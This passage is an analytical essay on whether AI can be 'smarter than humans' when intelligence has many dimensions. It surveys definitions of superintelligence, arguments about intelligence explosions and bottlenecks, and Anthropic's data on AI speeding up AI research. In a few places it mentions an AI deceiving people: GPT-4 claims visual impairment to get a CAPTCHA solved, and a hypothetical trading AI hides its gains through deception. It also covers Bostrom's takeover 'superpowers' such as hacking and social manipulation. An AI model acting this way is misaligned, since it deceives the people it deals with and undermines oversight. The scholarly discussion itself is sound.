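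The evolutionary argument seems right that large improvements to an old and useful trait are unlikely to come without serious drawbacks. But evolution selects for reproduction, and a better memory might have required more food, which matters less to people who have plenty to eat. The argument is also weaker for designs that haven't been through long selection. Hills and Hertwig contrast drugs with education, which spreads by teaching and not through genes. A new kind of AI system may be far from the best possible design, which would leave room to improve several abilities at once.

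### Keeping the old version

Software has an advantage over brains here, because a developer can keep the old version and use whichever is better for each task. Suppose the old version scores 80 on translation and 50 on mathematics, while the new one scores 60 and 70. A system that always picked the better version for the task would score 80 and 70, matching or beating each version on both abilities.

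Now suppose the chooser picks the better version 90% of the time and that its mistakes have nothing to do with how hard the questions are. The pair's scores are

- translation: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78
- mathematics: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68.

The pair is 18 points better than the old version at mathematics but 2 points worse at translation, so the update is still not a Pareto improvement. In general, the loss is the chooser's error rate multiplied by the gap between the versions. With a gap of 20 points, the chooser must be right 97.5% of the time to limit the loss to half a point.

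A chooser that favors the old version reduces the loss on translation, but also the gain on mathematics. If it sends 99% of translation questions to the old version but only 70% of mathematics questions to the new one, the pair scores 79.8 on translation and 64 on mathematics. The loss on translation falls to 0.2 points, but the gain on mathematics falls from 18 points to 14.

Translation is easy to tell from mathematics, and a user could state which one is needed. If every question reaches the right version, the loss disappears. Choosing between two versions on individual questions of the same kind is much harder, because it requires predicting which answer is correct. Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence to look for negative flips among all MMLU-Pro questions. This method gave a random flip a higher risk than a random other question only 59 to 63% of the time, where guessing would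 give 50%.

Sheng and Lu also tested sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three cases, the net change in accuracy was −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The gain came from a programming test with at most 164 problems, so it amounts to about three problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signal after seeing the results. Going back to the old model fixes some flips but loses some of the new model's correct answers.

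A reliable way to check answers would solve this problem. For programming, the system could run the old version first, test its code, and call the new version only if the code failed. With a perfect check, every question that the old version got right would stay right, so there would be no negative flips. The pair could also score higher than either version alone. With the scores in the example, it would get 92 on the first ability and 85 on the second if the two versions' errors were independent.

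Checking takes time and computation. The system would call the new version on 20% of questions for the first ability and 50% for the second, so it would average 1.2 runs per question for the first and 1.5 for the second, plus the checks. Running both versions at once would save time but always take two runs. If response time or cost is one of the dimensions, the pair is still worse than the old version on at least one dimension unless faster or cheaper hardware makes up the difference. Storage also grows, since a developer who keeps every version has eleven after ten updates.

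Checking also requires that a wrong answer do no harm before the check. A programmer can try again after a program fails a test, but a surgeon can't perform an operation in two ways and keep the better result. Theorem 18 still applies to the pair over all computable environments, because the pair is itself an agent.

### Better designs that require temporary losses

An agent that refuses every loss might never reach some better designs. One example is a typist who uses two fingers and looks at the keys.

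| Technique | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two fingers, looking | 5 | 5 |
| Ten fingers, looking | 3 | 5 |
| Two fingers, not looking | 5 | 2 |
| Ten fingers, not looking | 8 | 8 |

The last technique Pareto-dominates the first. But a typist who changes one habit at a time has to pass through a worse technique to reach it, so if they accept only Pareto improvements, they will never start changing their technique.

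Truong and Truong (2026) base a theory of intelligence on this idea in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*. They compare whole sequences of actions by their total scores on several measures. A "Pareto trap" is a set of sequences that no small change can improve without loss, although some sequence outside the set dominates them. By definition, the agent can reach that sequence only through a temporary loss, so the substantive claim is that such traps exist and explain why learning systems stop improving.

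The proof that traps exist contains a contradiction. It takes a separate group of sequences from among those that no other sequence dominates, then relies on the claim that sequences elsewhere dominate them. The typing example shows that traps are possible, but the proof doesn't establish that they are common.

The evidence is a small simulation, and it doesn't contain a trap either. At each of 30 steps, an agent can stay at its current level of complexity or incur a cost to move up. Each step has an immediate cost and an opportunity cost. A short-sighted agent stays at the bottom, with a total immediate cost of 3 and a total opportunity cost of 30. An agent that climbs three levels and then stays there has totals of 9.15 and 11.85. Its combined cost is much lower, at 21 against 33, but its immediate cost is higher, so neither sequence dominates the other. No sequence can dominate staying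 at the bottom, because every other sequence has a higher immediate cost. The simulation does show that looking only one step ahead can lead to a higher combined cost, but that is much less surprising than a trap would be.

Truong and Truong present their work as conceptual and don't claim that the simulation is realistic. They also propose a weighted sum of three quantities as an index of how hard a trap is to escape, but they don't specify how to choose the weights or how to measure the quantities in a large system.

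Traps disappear if the agent compares complete sequences of changes and isn't limited to small ones. In practice, a developer can train a new design separately and keep the old one in service until the new one is ready. The developer spends time and computation on this, but users never experience the temporary loss in performance. A typist learning a new technique doesn't have this option and has to work more slowly for a few weeks. Similarly, an evolving species has to survive every intermediate generation.

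## What "smarter than humans" means when abilities differ

A forecast that AI will become "smarter than humans" can mean different things, depending on which humans and which abilities the forecaster has in mind. It could mean that AI will beat the average person at most things or that it will beat the best person in the world at everything, and a system could do the first without the second.

### Which humans?

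Here are three invented people and three invented AI systems, scored on three abilities.

| | Planning | Programming | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Cal | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of the three people | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Best person on each ability | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| System P | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| System Q | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| System R | 10 | 9 | 10 |

P beats the average person on every ability, but it doesn't dominate anyone, because each of the three people is better than P at something. P also has a higher total than any of them, 19 against Ann's 18. Q strictly dominates Ben but is below average at planning and persuasion. So neither beating the average on every ability nor beating a particular person on every ability implies the other. Only R beats the best person on each ability, which is the same as strictly dominating all three people.

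In a large population, R's standard is far higher than any one person's profile. Suppose a million people take a set of tests, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities. The top scorer on one ability will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that ability, but only about 2.4 on any other. A system that beats the best person on each ability has to score more than about 4.9 standard deviations above average on all of them.

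Even R might do worse than a group. If three urgent jobs arrive at once, Ann, Ben and Cal can each take one, while R may have to do them in turn. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a higher standard, a system vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

### What the definitions require

The statistician I. J. Good set a standard like R's in 1965. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If this is taken literally, no machine could qualify, because many people already play perfect tic-tac-toe, which nothing can surpass. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, fixes this by requiring that in every cognitive domain a system be either better than all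 humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nobody could do better.

Bostrom's definitions leave room for exceptions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", in which he included social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they do much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a later piece for Edge, he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote of "virtually all domains of interest" and compared the system with "humans" instead of the best human brains.

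| Definition | Whom the system must beat | Where | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | much |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | all humans | all cognitive domains | a significant margin, unless already optimal |

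Because of the words "practically" and "virtually", Bostrom's definition doesn't require dominance, but it does require a way of dividing up and counting domains. Suppose there are 40 domains, and a system greatly exceeds everyone in 38 of them but is worse than a ten-year-old in the other two. Most people would probably accept that 38 out of 40 is virtually all, even though the system is incomparable with the ten-year-old. But if someone splits one of the two weak domains into ten smaller ones, the system is ahead in only 38 out of 49.

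Yudkowsky adds a different kind of requirement, which doesn't involve counting domains. He calls it instrumental efficiency. Let U be what the agent is trying to achieve, and let E[U | π] be how much of it we expect the agent to get by following policy π. If we can think of a policy π₁ for which

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁],

then we should not expect a superintelligence to follow π₀. It may not follow π₁ either, because it may have found something better still. In short, no human should be able to foresee a better policy than the system's own. Yudkowsky makes the same point about beliefs. If someone expects a superintelligence to underestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun because hydrogen is light, they should remember that the system knows hydrogen is light too.

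Unlike dominance, this standard allows for bad luck. If a machine has two buttons and allows only one press, a person who happens to press the right button will do better than a system that presses the wrong one. The system still meets the standard, because nobody could have foreseen which button was right, so no other policy was foreseeably better. Theorem 18 rules out dominance over all computable environments, but it doesn't rule out meeting this standard.

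But a narrow system can meet the standard. A strong chess engine meets it for chess moves, since no unaided person can reliably point out a better one. The standard is demanding only when the goal depends on many kinds of knowledge and skill. It is also hard for observers to check, because an action that looks foolish may serve a goal they have misunderstood. Where everyone agrees on the goal, testers could let experts override the system's decisions and see whether results improve. If the system succeeds in 70% of trials alone and 75% when an expert can override it, the expert can foresee something that the system can't.

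### Kelly's argument and Felten's reply

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly argues that none of these definitions describes a real possibility. His main argument has roughly this form:

1. Intelligence consists of many types of cognition, and each of them varies separately.
2. Different minds combine them in different amounts, so no single scale can rank all minds.
3. "Smarter than humans" makes sense only if there is such a scale.
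4. Therefore "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

For the second step, Kelly asks readers to try ranking eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which people can't do, although people are better at most other things.

In the Princeton CITP post that used the baseball example, Ed Felten accepts that intelligence may have several dimensions but rejects the third step, because a system that beats a person on every dimension is smarter than that person on any scale. His reply works, and Kelly's own essay supports it. Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction would make no sense if doing everything better than people were meaningless.

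The more serious part of Kelly's case is therefore his prediction that a general-purpose mind can't match specialized ones at their own jobs. He bases it on the engineering rule that nobody can optimize every dimension at once. He compares this with physical work, where machines as a group have long beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

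Trade-offs of this kind exist, but they don't establish the prediction. To be smarter than people, a general system has to outperform people, not specialized machines. A phone may take worse pictures than a professional camera and be less capable at arithmetic than a scientific calculator, yet do both better than any person. A developer can also combine several specialized programs into one system, though this takes more computation. Whether one system could cover everything people do is an open empirical question.

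The commenter who asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence also objected that if machine intelligence works differently from human intelligence, the word may refer to two different things. In that case, people who call the machine superior have changed the standard of comparison. This objection matters for claims about intelligence in general, since anyone can dispute a finding of dominance by adding a dimension, but it matters less for claims about tasks that people chose in advance because they care about the results. A hospital, for example, can compare a doctor with an AI system on diagnosis without a theory of what intelligence is.

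Felten also concluded that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, on more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. A question like "When will AI be smarter than us?" then has a different answer for each ability and each person.

### Savants and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant systems" for systems that are ahead of humans on some dimensions and behind on others. She uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savants and superintelligences. Her examples of savants are GPT-4-era chatbots. They could write ten pages in seconds and scored in the 99th percentile on a verbal college-admissions test, but they also invented facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed.

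Schneider argues that AI may never pass through a human-level stage. She defines "strict AGI" as a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots are already too fast to qualify, and developers have no reason to slow them down. If their weaknesses disappeared, they would go directly from savant to superintelligence. People who are waiting for a humanlike system as a warning could therefore miss the move to superintelligence.

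Recent test results fit her description. On the four-ability version of Epoch AI's index, the best models outscore even committees of experts on scientific knowledge and reasoning. But GPT-5 did far worse than ordinary people on the image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer systems may have narrowed that gap.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further than Schneider and reject the human level as a point on a scale. They have three complaints about it:

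- It shifts. People regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it.
- It is vague. A formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.
- It is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, so it isn't obvious why humans should be the standard.

These complaints reflect a doubt about whether general intelligence is a single capacity. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take complex processing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no clear reason to count them as parts of one capacity. They add that people achieve their goals only in a narrow range of places; nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

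These are good objections to "human-level" as a measurement, but we can still compare a system with people on a stated list of human tasks. Such a list is anthropocentric, which is appropriate if the question is whether AI could replace people at their jobs or defeat them in a conflict.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", as opposed to the familiar intelligence of beings that think like us. They discuss adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people can't see but that cause a classifier to mislabel them. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers were responding consistently to real features that people couldn't see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general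 intelligence.

They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. Both conclusions seem right, but a single reliable failure refutes a claim of dominance over people. Such a failure can also matter a great deal in practice if somebody is looking for it. A flaw that affects one ordinary photo in a million hardly matters in an app that sorts holiday pictures, but it could be serious in a security camera, because a burglar could create the conditions that trigger it.

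Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to stay ahead of AI at some things for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This is plausible but not certain, because a difference in design doesn't guarantee that each design will be better at something people care about.

### Three concepts in one book

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), argues that Bostrom's book depends on switching between three concepts of intelligence:

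- **Breadth:** the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do.
- **Quantity:** a general effectiveness at thinking that one number can measure.
- **Planning:** skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The post then rates how likely four developments in Bostrom's argument would be under each concept. A quick takeoff is a rapid rise from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. The superpowers are six abilities, such as hacking and social manipulation, that could help an AI take control. An example of an absurd goal is making as many paperclips as possible.

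| Concept | Quick takeoff | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | highly unlikely | highly likely | highly unlikely | unlikely |
| Quantity | likely | highly unlikely | unclear | unclear |
| Planning | unclear | highly unlikely | likely | likely |

No concept makes all four likely, so the post concludes that Bostrom's argument fails. It describes the ratings as vague and subjective.

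It is fair to demand that an argument use one concept throughout, because a premise that is true of broad ability can't be combined with one that is true only of planning. But the concepts overlap more than they appear to in the table. People predict and plan, so a system with the breadth of human ability can too. Anything that follows from skill at planning will also be true of the broad system, unless one of its other abilities prevents it.

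According to the post, a system able to ponder moral dilemmas, write poetry and examine its own desires would be extraordinarily unlikely to go on believing that it had reason only to make paperclips. One commenter replied that some famous intellectuals have combined literary talent and moral philosophy with terrible aims. It also seems possible to understand a moral argument without being moved by it, as a lawyer can explain the other side's case without adopting it. If so, the post's claim is too strong, and a system with broad abilities could have both the superpowers and an absurd goal. The takeoff would still be in doubt, because broad abilities don't supply a single quantity that could drive its own growth, though the same commenter thought an AI might instead improve several variables at once.

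### What a particular outcome requires

Much of this dispute concerns whether a system could exceed people at everything or nearly everything. For many outcomes that people hope for or fear, it wouldn't have to. Suppose an outcome needs a minimum level tᵢ on each ability i in some set S. An agent with scores xᵢ has the necessary abilities if

xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i in S.

Whether a system can do a project depends only on its scores for the abilities the project needs. Suppose a project needs 7 for planning and 7 for programming. None of the three people in the table can do it alone, since Ann can't program well enough and the other two can't plan well enough. A system that scores 7 for planning, 7 for programming and 1 for persuasion can do it. The system still fails Good's definition, because it is worse than all three people at persuasion and so dominates none of them.

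This weaker claim survives most of the objections. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't affect it, because the claim doesn't require adding them up. Felten's reply is correct but sets a stricter standard than necessary. Schneider's savants may qualify for some outcomes and not others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel already treat intelligence as relative to goals and environments. However, the strange ability profiles they expect would make it harder to predict from a few tests which outcomes a system could bring about. The forum post's complaint still partly applies, since anyone making an argument that involves several outcomes has to name the abilities each one requires and give reasons to expect one system to have them all.

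Yudkowsky similarly thinks that many or most of the problems researchers expect from advanced AI would first appear before full superintelligence, so assuming superintelligence is usually sufficient reason to expect them but rarely necessary.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on superpowers, lists the six abilities as improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an agent as having one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined. According to the guide, he also thinks that a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful and has no opponents, could take over much of the accessible universe with strength in only a few narrow areas, and that human intelligence is already enough for this. This claim is not evidence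 that a few strong abilities would be enough against people who were trying to stop the agent.

An agent that is better than people at every cognitive task is smarter than they are, however the abilities are weighted, but that isn't sufficient for it to have large effects. The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's assumption that a big gain in intelligence would bring a big gain in power. Davis says that brain size grew much more before humans appeared than it did in the step that produced humans, yet the earlier growth had no comparable effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to relate to us as we relate to a mouse, and Davis asks what would happen if it related to us more as an elephant relates to a mouse.

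Kelly also objects to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles, and experiments on living cells take time however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could cure ageing in a week. The objection is weaker for outcomes that depend mainly on software, because a system can run many of its tests on a computer.

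### Making up for a missing ability

An agent that lacks one ability may be able to get the same result with other abilities. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, explains Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. He describes three forms of superintelligence. One thinks as people do but much faster, another consists of many smaller minds working together, and a third can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily better at the tasks they can do. Each is suited to different tasks, so they differ in direct reach. But Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the others, which would give them all the same indirect reach.

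In the shorter term, one kind of strength doesn't always replace another. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a bit quicker than one. Extra people help much more with reading a thousand documents, because they can divide the documents among themselves.

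Some abilities are easier to convert into others. An agent with money can hire people who have the skills it lacks. An agent that programs well can write tools, and one that is very good at AI research might build a system with the missing skill. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs, by hiring a person to solve it and claiming to be visually impaired. GPT-4 was weak at the task itself, but its language ability was enough to get help.

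To delegate well, an agent must at least notice that it needs help, tell good help from bad, and have enough time. A system that can't run a laboratory can pay someone who can, but paying won't help if it can't tell careful results from invented ones. Poor judgement about its own limits may therefore be harder to make up for than poor eyesight or a lack of hands. Delegation is also difficult in fast-moving situations, as when a driver has only a second to avoid a crash.

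What an AI can achieve with a single ability also depends on how people react. In the discussion under the guide to superpowers, one reader worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make traders appear in person and sign on paper, before they let one trader win so much. That seems right if the AI's gains were obvious. An AI that hid its gains behind thousands of accounts might keep trading for longer, but it would need to be good at deception as well as trading.

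## Self-improvement when intelligence has several dimensions

If a system that is very good at AI research builds a successor that is even better at it, the successor can do the same. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this repetition. The argument is only a few sentences long and depends on the phrase "better machines", but Good doesn't specify what the machines are better at.

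### Good's argument

Set out in steps, the passage that Chalmers quotes from Good is roughly this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design even better ones, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

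The argument doesn't need to treat intelligence as a single quantity to reach a machine that designs better than any human. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at design, however many dimensions intelligence has. Only its lead in design matters for this step, which would still hold if the machine were very bad at conversation.

The phrase "better machines" is ambiguous, because a good designer might produce a stronger chess program and a more accurate translator, neither of which can design anything. Step 4 holds only if the new machines are better at designing machines. Step 5 is about intelligence in general, so it also requires other abilities to improve. If one quantity governed every ability, design ability would improve along with the others. Otherwise the argument needs another premise to connect them.

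The argument for an intelligence explosion also needs each gain to carry over to the next generation. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers retells a parody that a teacher suggested to him. A superteacher would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One fault Chalmers finds is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The same could be true of machines that design machines. The argument therefore relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

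### Chalmers's version without a single intelligence

Chalmers first argues for an intelligence explosion by assuming that some measure of intelligence applies to every system. He then drops this assumption and uses two capacities instead. G is a capacity that might amplify itself, such as programming ability, and H is another capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Each capacity is measured by a positive number for every system.

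G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x could give to a system it creates. If a programmer at level 10 could create a program at level 12 but no higher, then G is 10 and G′ is 12. The argument uses three definitions:

- **Strict tracking.** G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Doubling G then at least doubles H.
- **Loose tracking.** G loosely tracks H if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y.
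- **Self-amplification.** G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x, meaning the chain of creations that starts with x and has more G at every link.

The premises are that G is self-amplifying relative to us, and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. The conclusion is that, if there are no defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them.

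By the premise about G, people can create a system with more G than they have, say 1.5 times as much. Strict tracking then implies that this system can create one with at least 1.5 times as much G as the best that people can create. The same holds for every later generation, so G rises a hundredfold within 12 generations. Because G loosely tracks H, any level of H can be reached by raising G enough.

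No step of this argument requires a Pareto improvement. The premise about G concerns only design ability, and the premise about H allows H to fall for a while. H could go 5, 3, 9, 6, 20, 15 over six generations, as long as it eventually rises above any given level and stays above it. An ability that appears in neither premise could vanish.

| Claim | What it requires of the new generations |
|---|---|
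| The process continues | Each is better at design |
| A particular ability ends up far above the human level | That ability rises enough in the long run |
| Every generation is more intelligent than the last, whatever the weights | Each dominates the last |

The argument supports only the claims in the first two rows, though forecasts of an intelligence explosion often sound like the one in the last row. The second claim also needs a separate defense for each ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he warns that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in artificial systems.

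He has a good reply to this problem. G doesn't have to track H itself if it tracks the ability to create systems that have H. A research system with no bedside manner could build a separate system for talking to patients. More abilities might therefore follow from better design, but the designer has to want to build such a system and be able to tell whether it works.

Chalmers also points out that a system far less intelligent overall than people could start the process if it could improve itself.

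### Two abilities over five generations

In a simple model of how far two abilities can separate, both start at 1. Research ability, which serves as G, grows by 50% per generation. The other ability grows at 0.2, 0 or −0.1 times that rate, so it changes by +10%, 0 or −5% per generation.

| Change in the other ability per generation | Research after five generations | Other ability after five generations | Last version compared with the original |
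|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 7.6 | 1.6 | strictly dominates it |
| 0 | 7.6 | 1 | dominates it, with a tie |
| −5% | 7.6 | 0.77 | incomparable |

The research loop runs equally well in all three cases. The +10% row fits what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world. The other rows fit a "contingent" one, where an ability that nobody works on can stagnate or decline through catastrophic forgetting. In the last row, the plain average rises from 1 to 4.2 even though one ability falls by almost a quarter.

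Research ability tracks the other ability only in the +10% row, and only weakly. Raising the other ability a hundredfold would take 49 generations, by which time research ability would be more than 400 million times its starting level. If research ability reached a physical limit before then, the other ability would never achieve that hundredfold gain.

These multiples also require a scale with equal units and a true zero, which no current measure of AI has. And the growth rate could fall. If each gain in research were half the previous one (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), research would never reach 2.4 times its starting level. The other ability, gaining 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, would improve by about 21% in total.

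### When one part of research holds up the rest

Research ability also has several dimensions, since an AI researcher has to choose questions, write code, run experiments and judge the results. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad explains how a slow part limits the whole. If programmers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

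In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the work as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Imagine a team that spends 60% of its time on coding. Coding ten times faster makes its research about 2.2 times faster, and coding fifty times faster makes it about 2.4 times faster. Even with unlimited coding speed, the remaining 40% still takes as long as before, so the team can never work more than 2.5 times as fast. To go ten times faster, it would also have to do everything else four times faster.

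The formula holds only if the team keeps doing the same mix of work. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers may try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard and trying one. They may also take on jobs that weren't worth doing before. Total output could then rise by more than 2.5 times, although the extra jobs are probably less valuable than the ones the team was already doing.

A lead in one part of research isn't enough to sustain self-improvement. A system that was superhuman at coding and ordinary at everything else would speed up development of the next generation only a little. Successive systems have to improve at whichever part of the work is currently slowest, though this is still much less than improving at everything people can do.

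### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a test the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

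The 52 measures how fast the finished program runs, not how fast Claude does research, so it can't be used as s in the formula. A similar gain on Anthropic's own training code would make experiments take much less compute, but engineers have presumably tuned that code already, which leaves less room for improvement.

Broader measures show smaller gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was 4 times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

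Anthropic's formal assessments are more cautious still. According to a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, the company judged that Mythos Preview, the model behind the 52-fold result, did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because in daily use it didn't seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it reached a similar conclusion and added that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

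These results are compatible if the gains are concentrated in some parts of the work. People at Anthropic expect review to be the next bottleneck, since Claude may produce code faster than they can check it. Experiments also still need computing power, however quickly someone can set them up. Staff may also overestimate how much the tools help them. The company measured all of this itself, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each explanation contributes.

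Anthropic regards choosing goals as Claude's main weakness in research, and it has tried to measure progress there. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than researchers in general, and the rise between models is more informative.

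In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

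Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that choosing problems makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and everything else became instant, research could go up to 20 times faster. That limit counts only human time, so waiting for experiments would lower it.

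In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if one does, the successor might not be better than its predecessor, let alone better at everything.

### Will the improvements keep coming?

Thorstad accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that intelligence is one thing. He disputes how fast it can grow, so his objections apply equally to a version of the argument that is only about research ability.

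Thorstad begins with how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with doubling every two years. Many accounts of an explosion therefore assume faster growth that lasts. But fast growth often ends. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, while the forecasts he cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion.

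Thorstad's most important reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

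This seems right, but it doesn't necessarily mean that progress slows, since each generation of researchers would also be more capable. Suppose AI does all the research, each improvement raises its ability by 50%, and the first takes a year. Whether progress slows then depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

| Effort needed, compared with the previous improvement | Time needed, compared with the previous improvement | Time for five improvements |
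|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 13% less | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 times | the same | 5 years |
| 2 times | 33% more | 9.6 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress still speeds up in the top row. The disagreement is therefore about whether difficulty or ability grows faster.

Thorstad reports that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. That is about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the ability of the designers of the next chip, progress would have accelerated enormously.

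Thorstad also argues that more transistors don't bring proportionately more research ability. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Part of that contrast comes from the choice of scale, since a linear rise in chess rating corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of winning.

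Thorstad is also right that Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a small difference in design ability determined whether they could design a computer or nothing important. As Thorstad replies, this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Using G for design ability throughout avoids the switch, but then the example no longer supports proportionality, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. In his later reply, Chalmers concedes that the success of his argument may depend largely on proportionality, and that he has no conclusive case.

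His fallback argument is that even if AI systems hardly improved as thinkers, one that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses did for the Manhattan Project in five years would be far beyond us. Kelly's objection that experiments take time would still apply.

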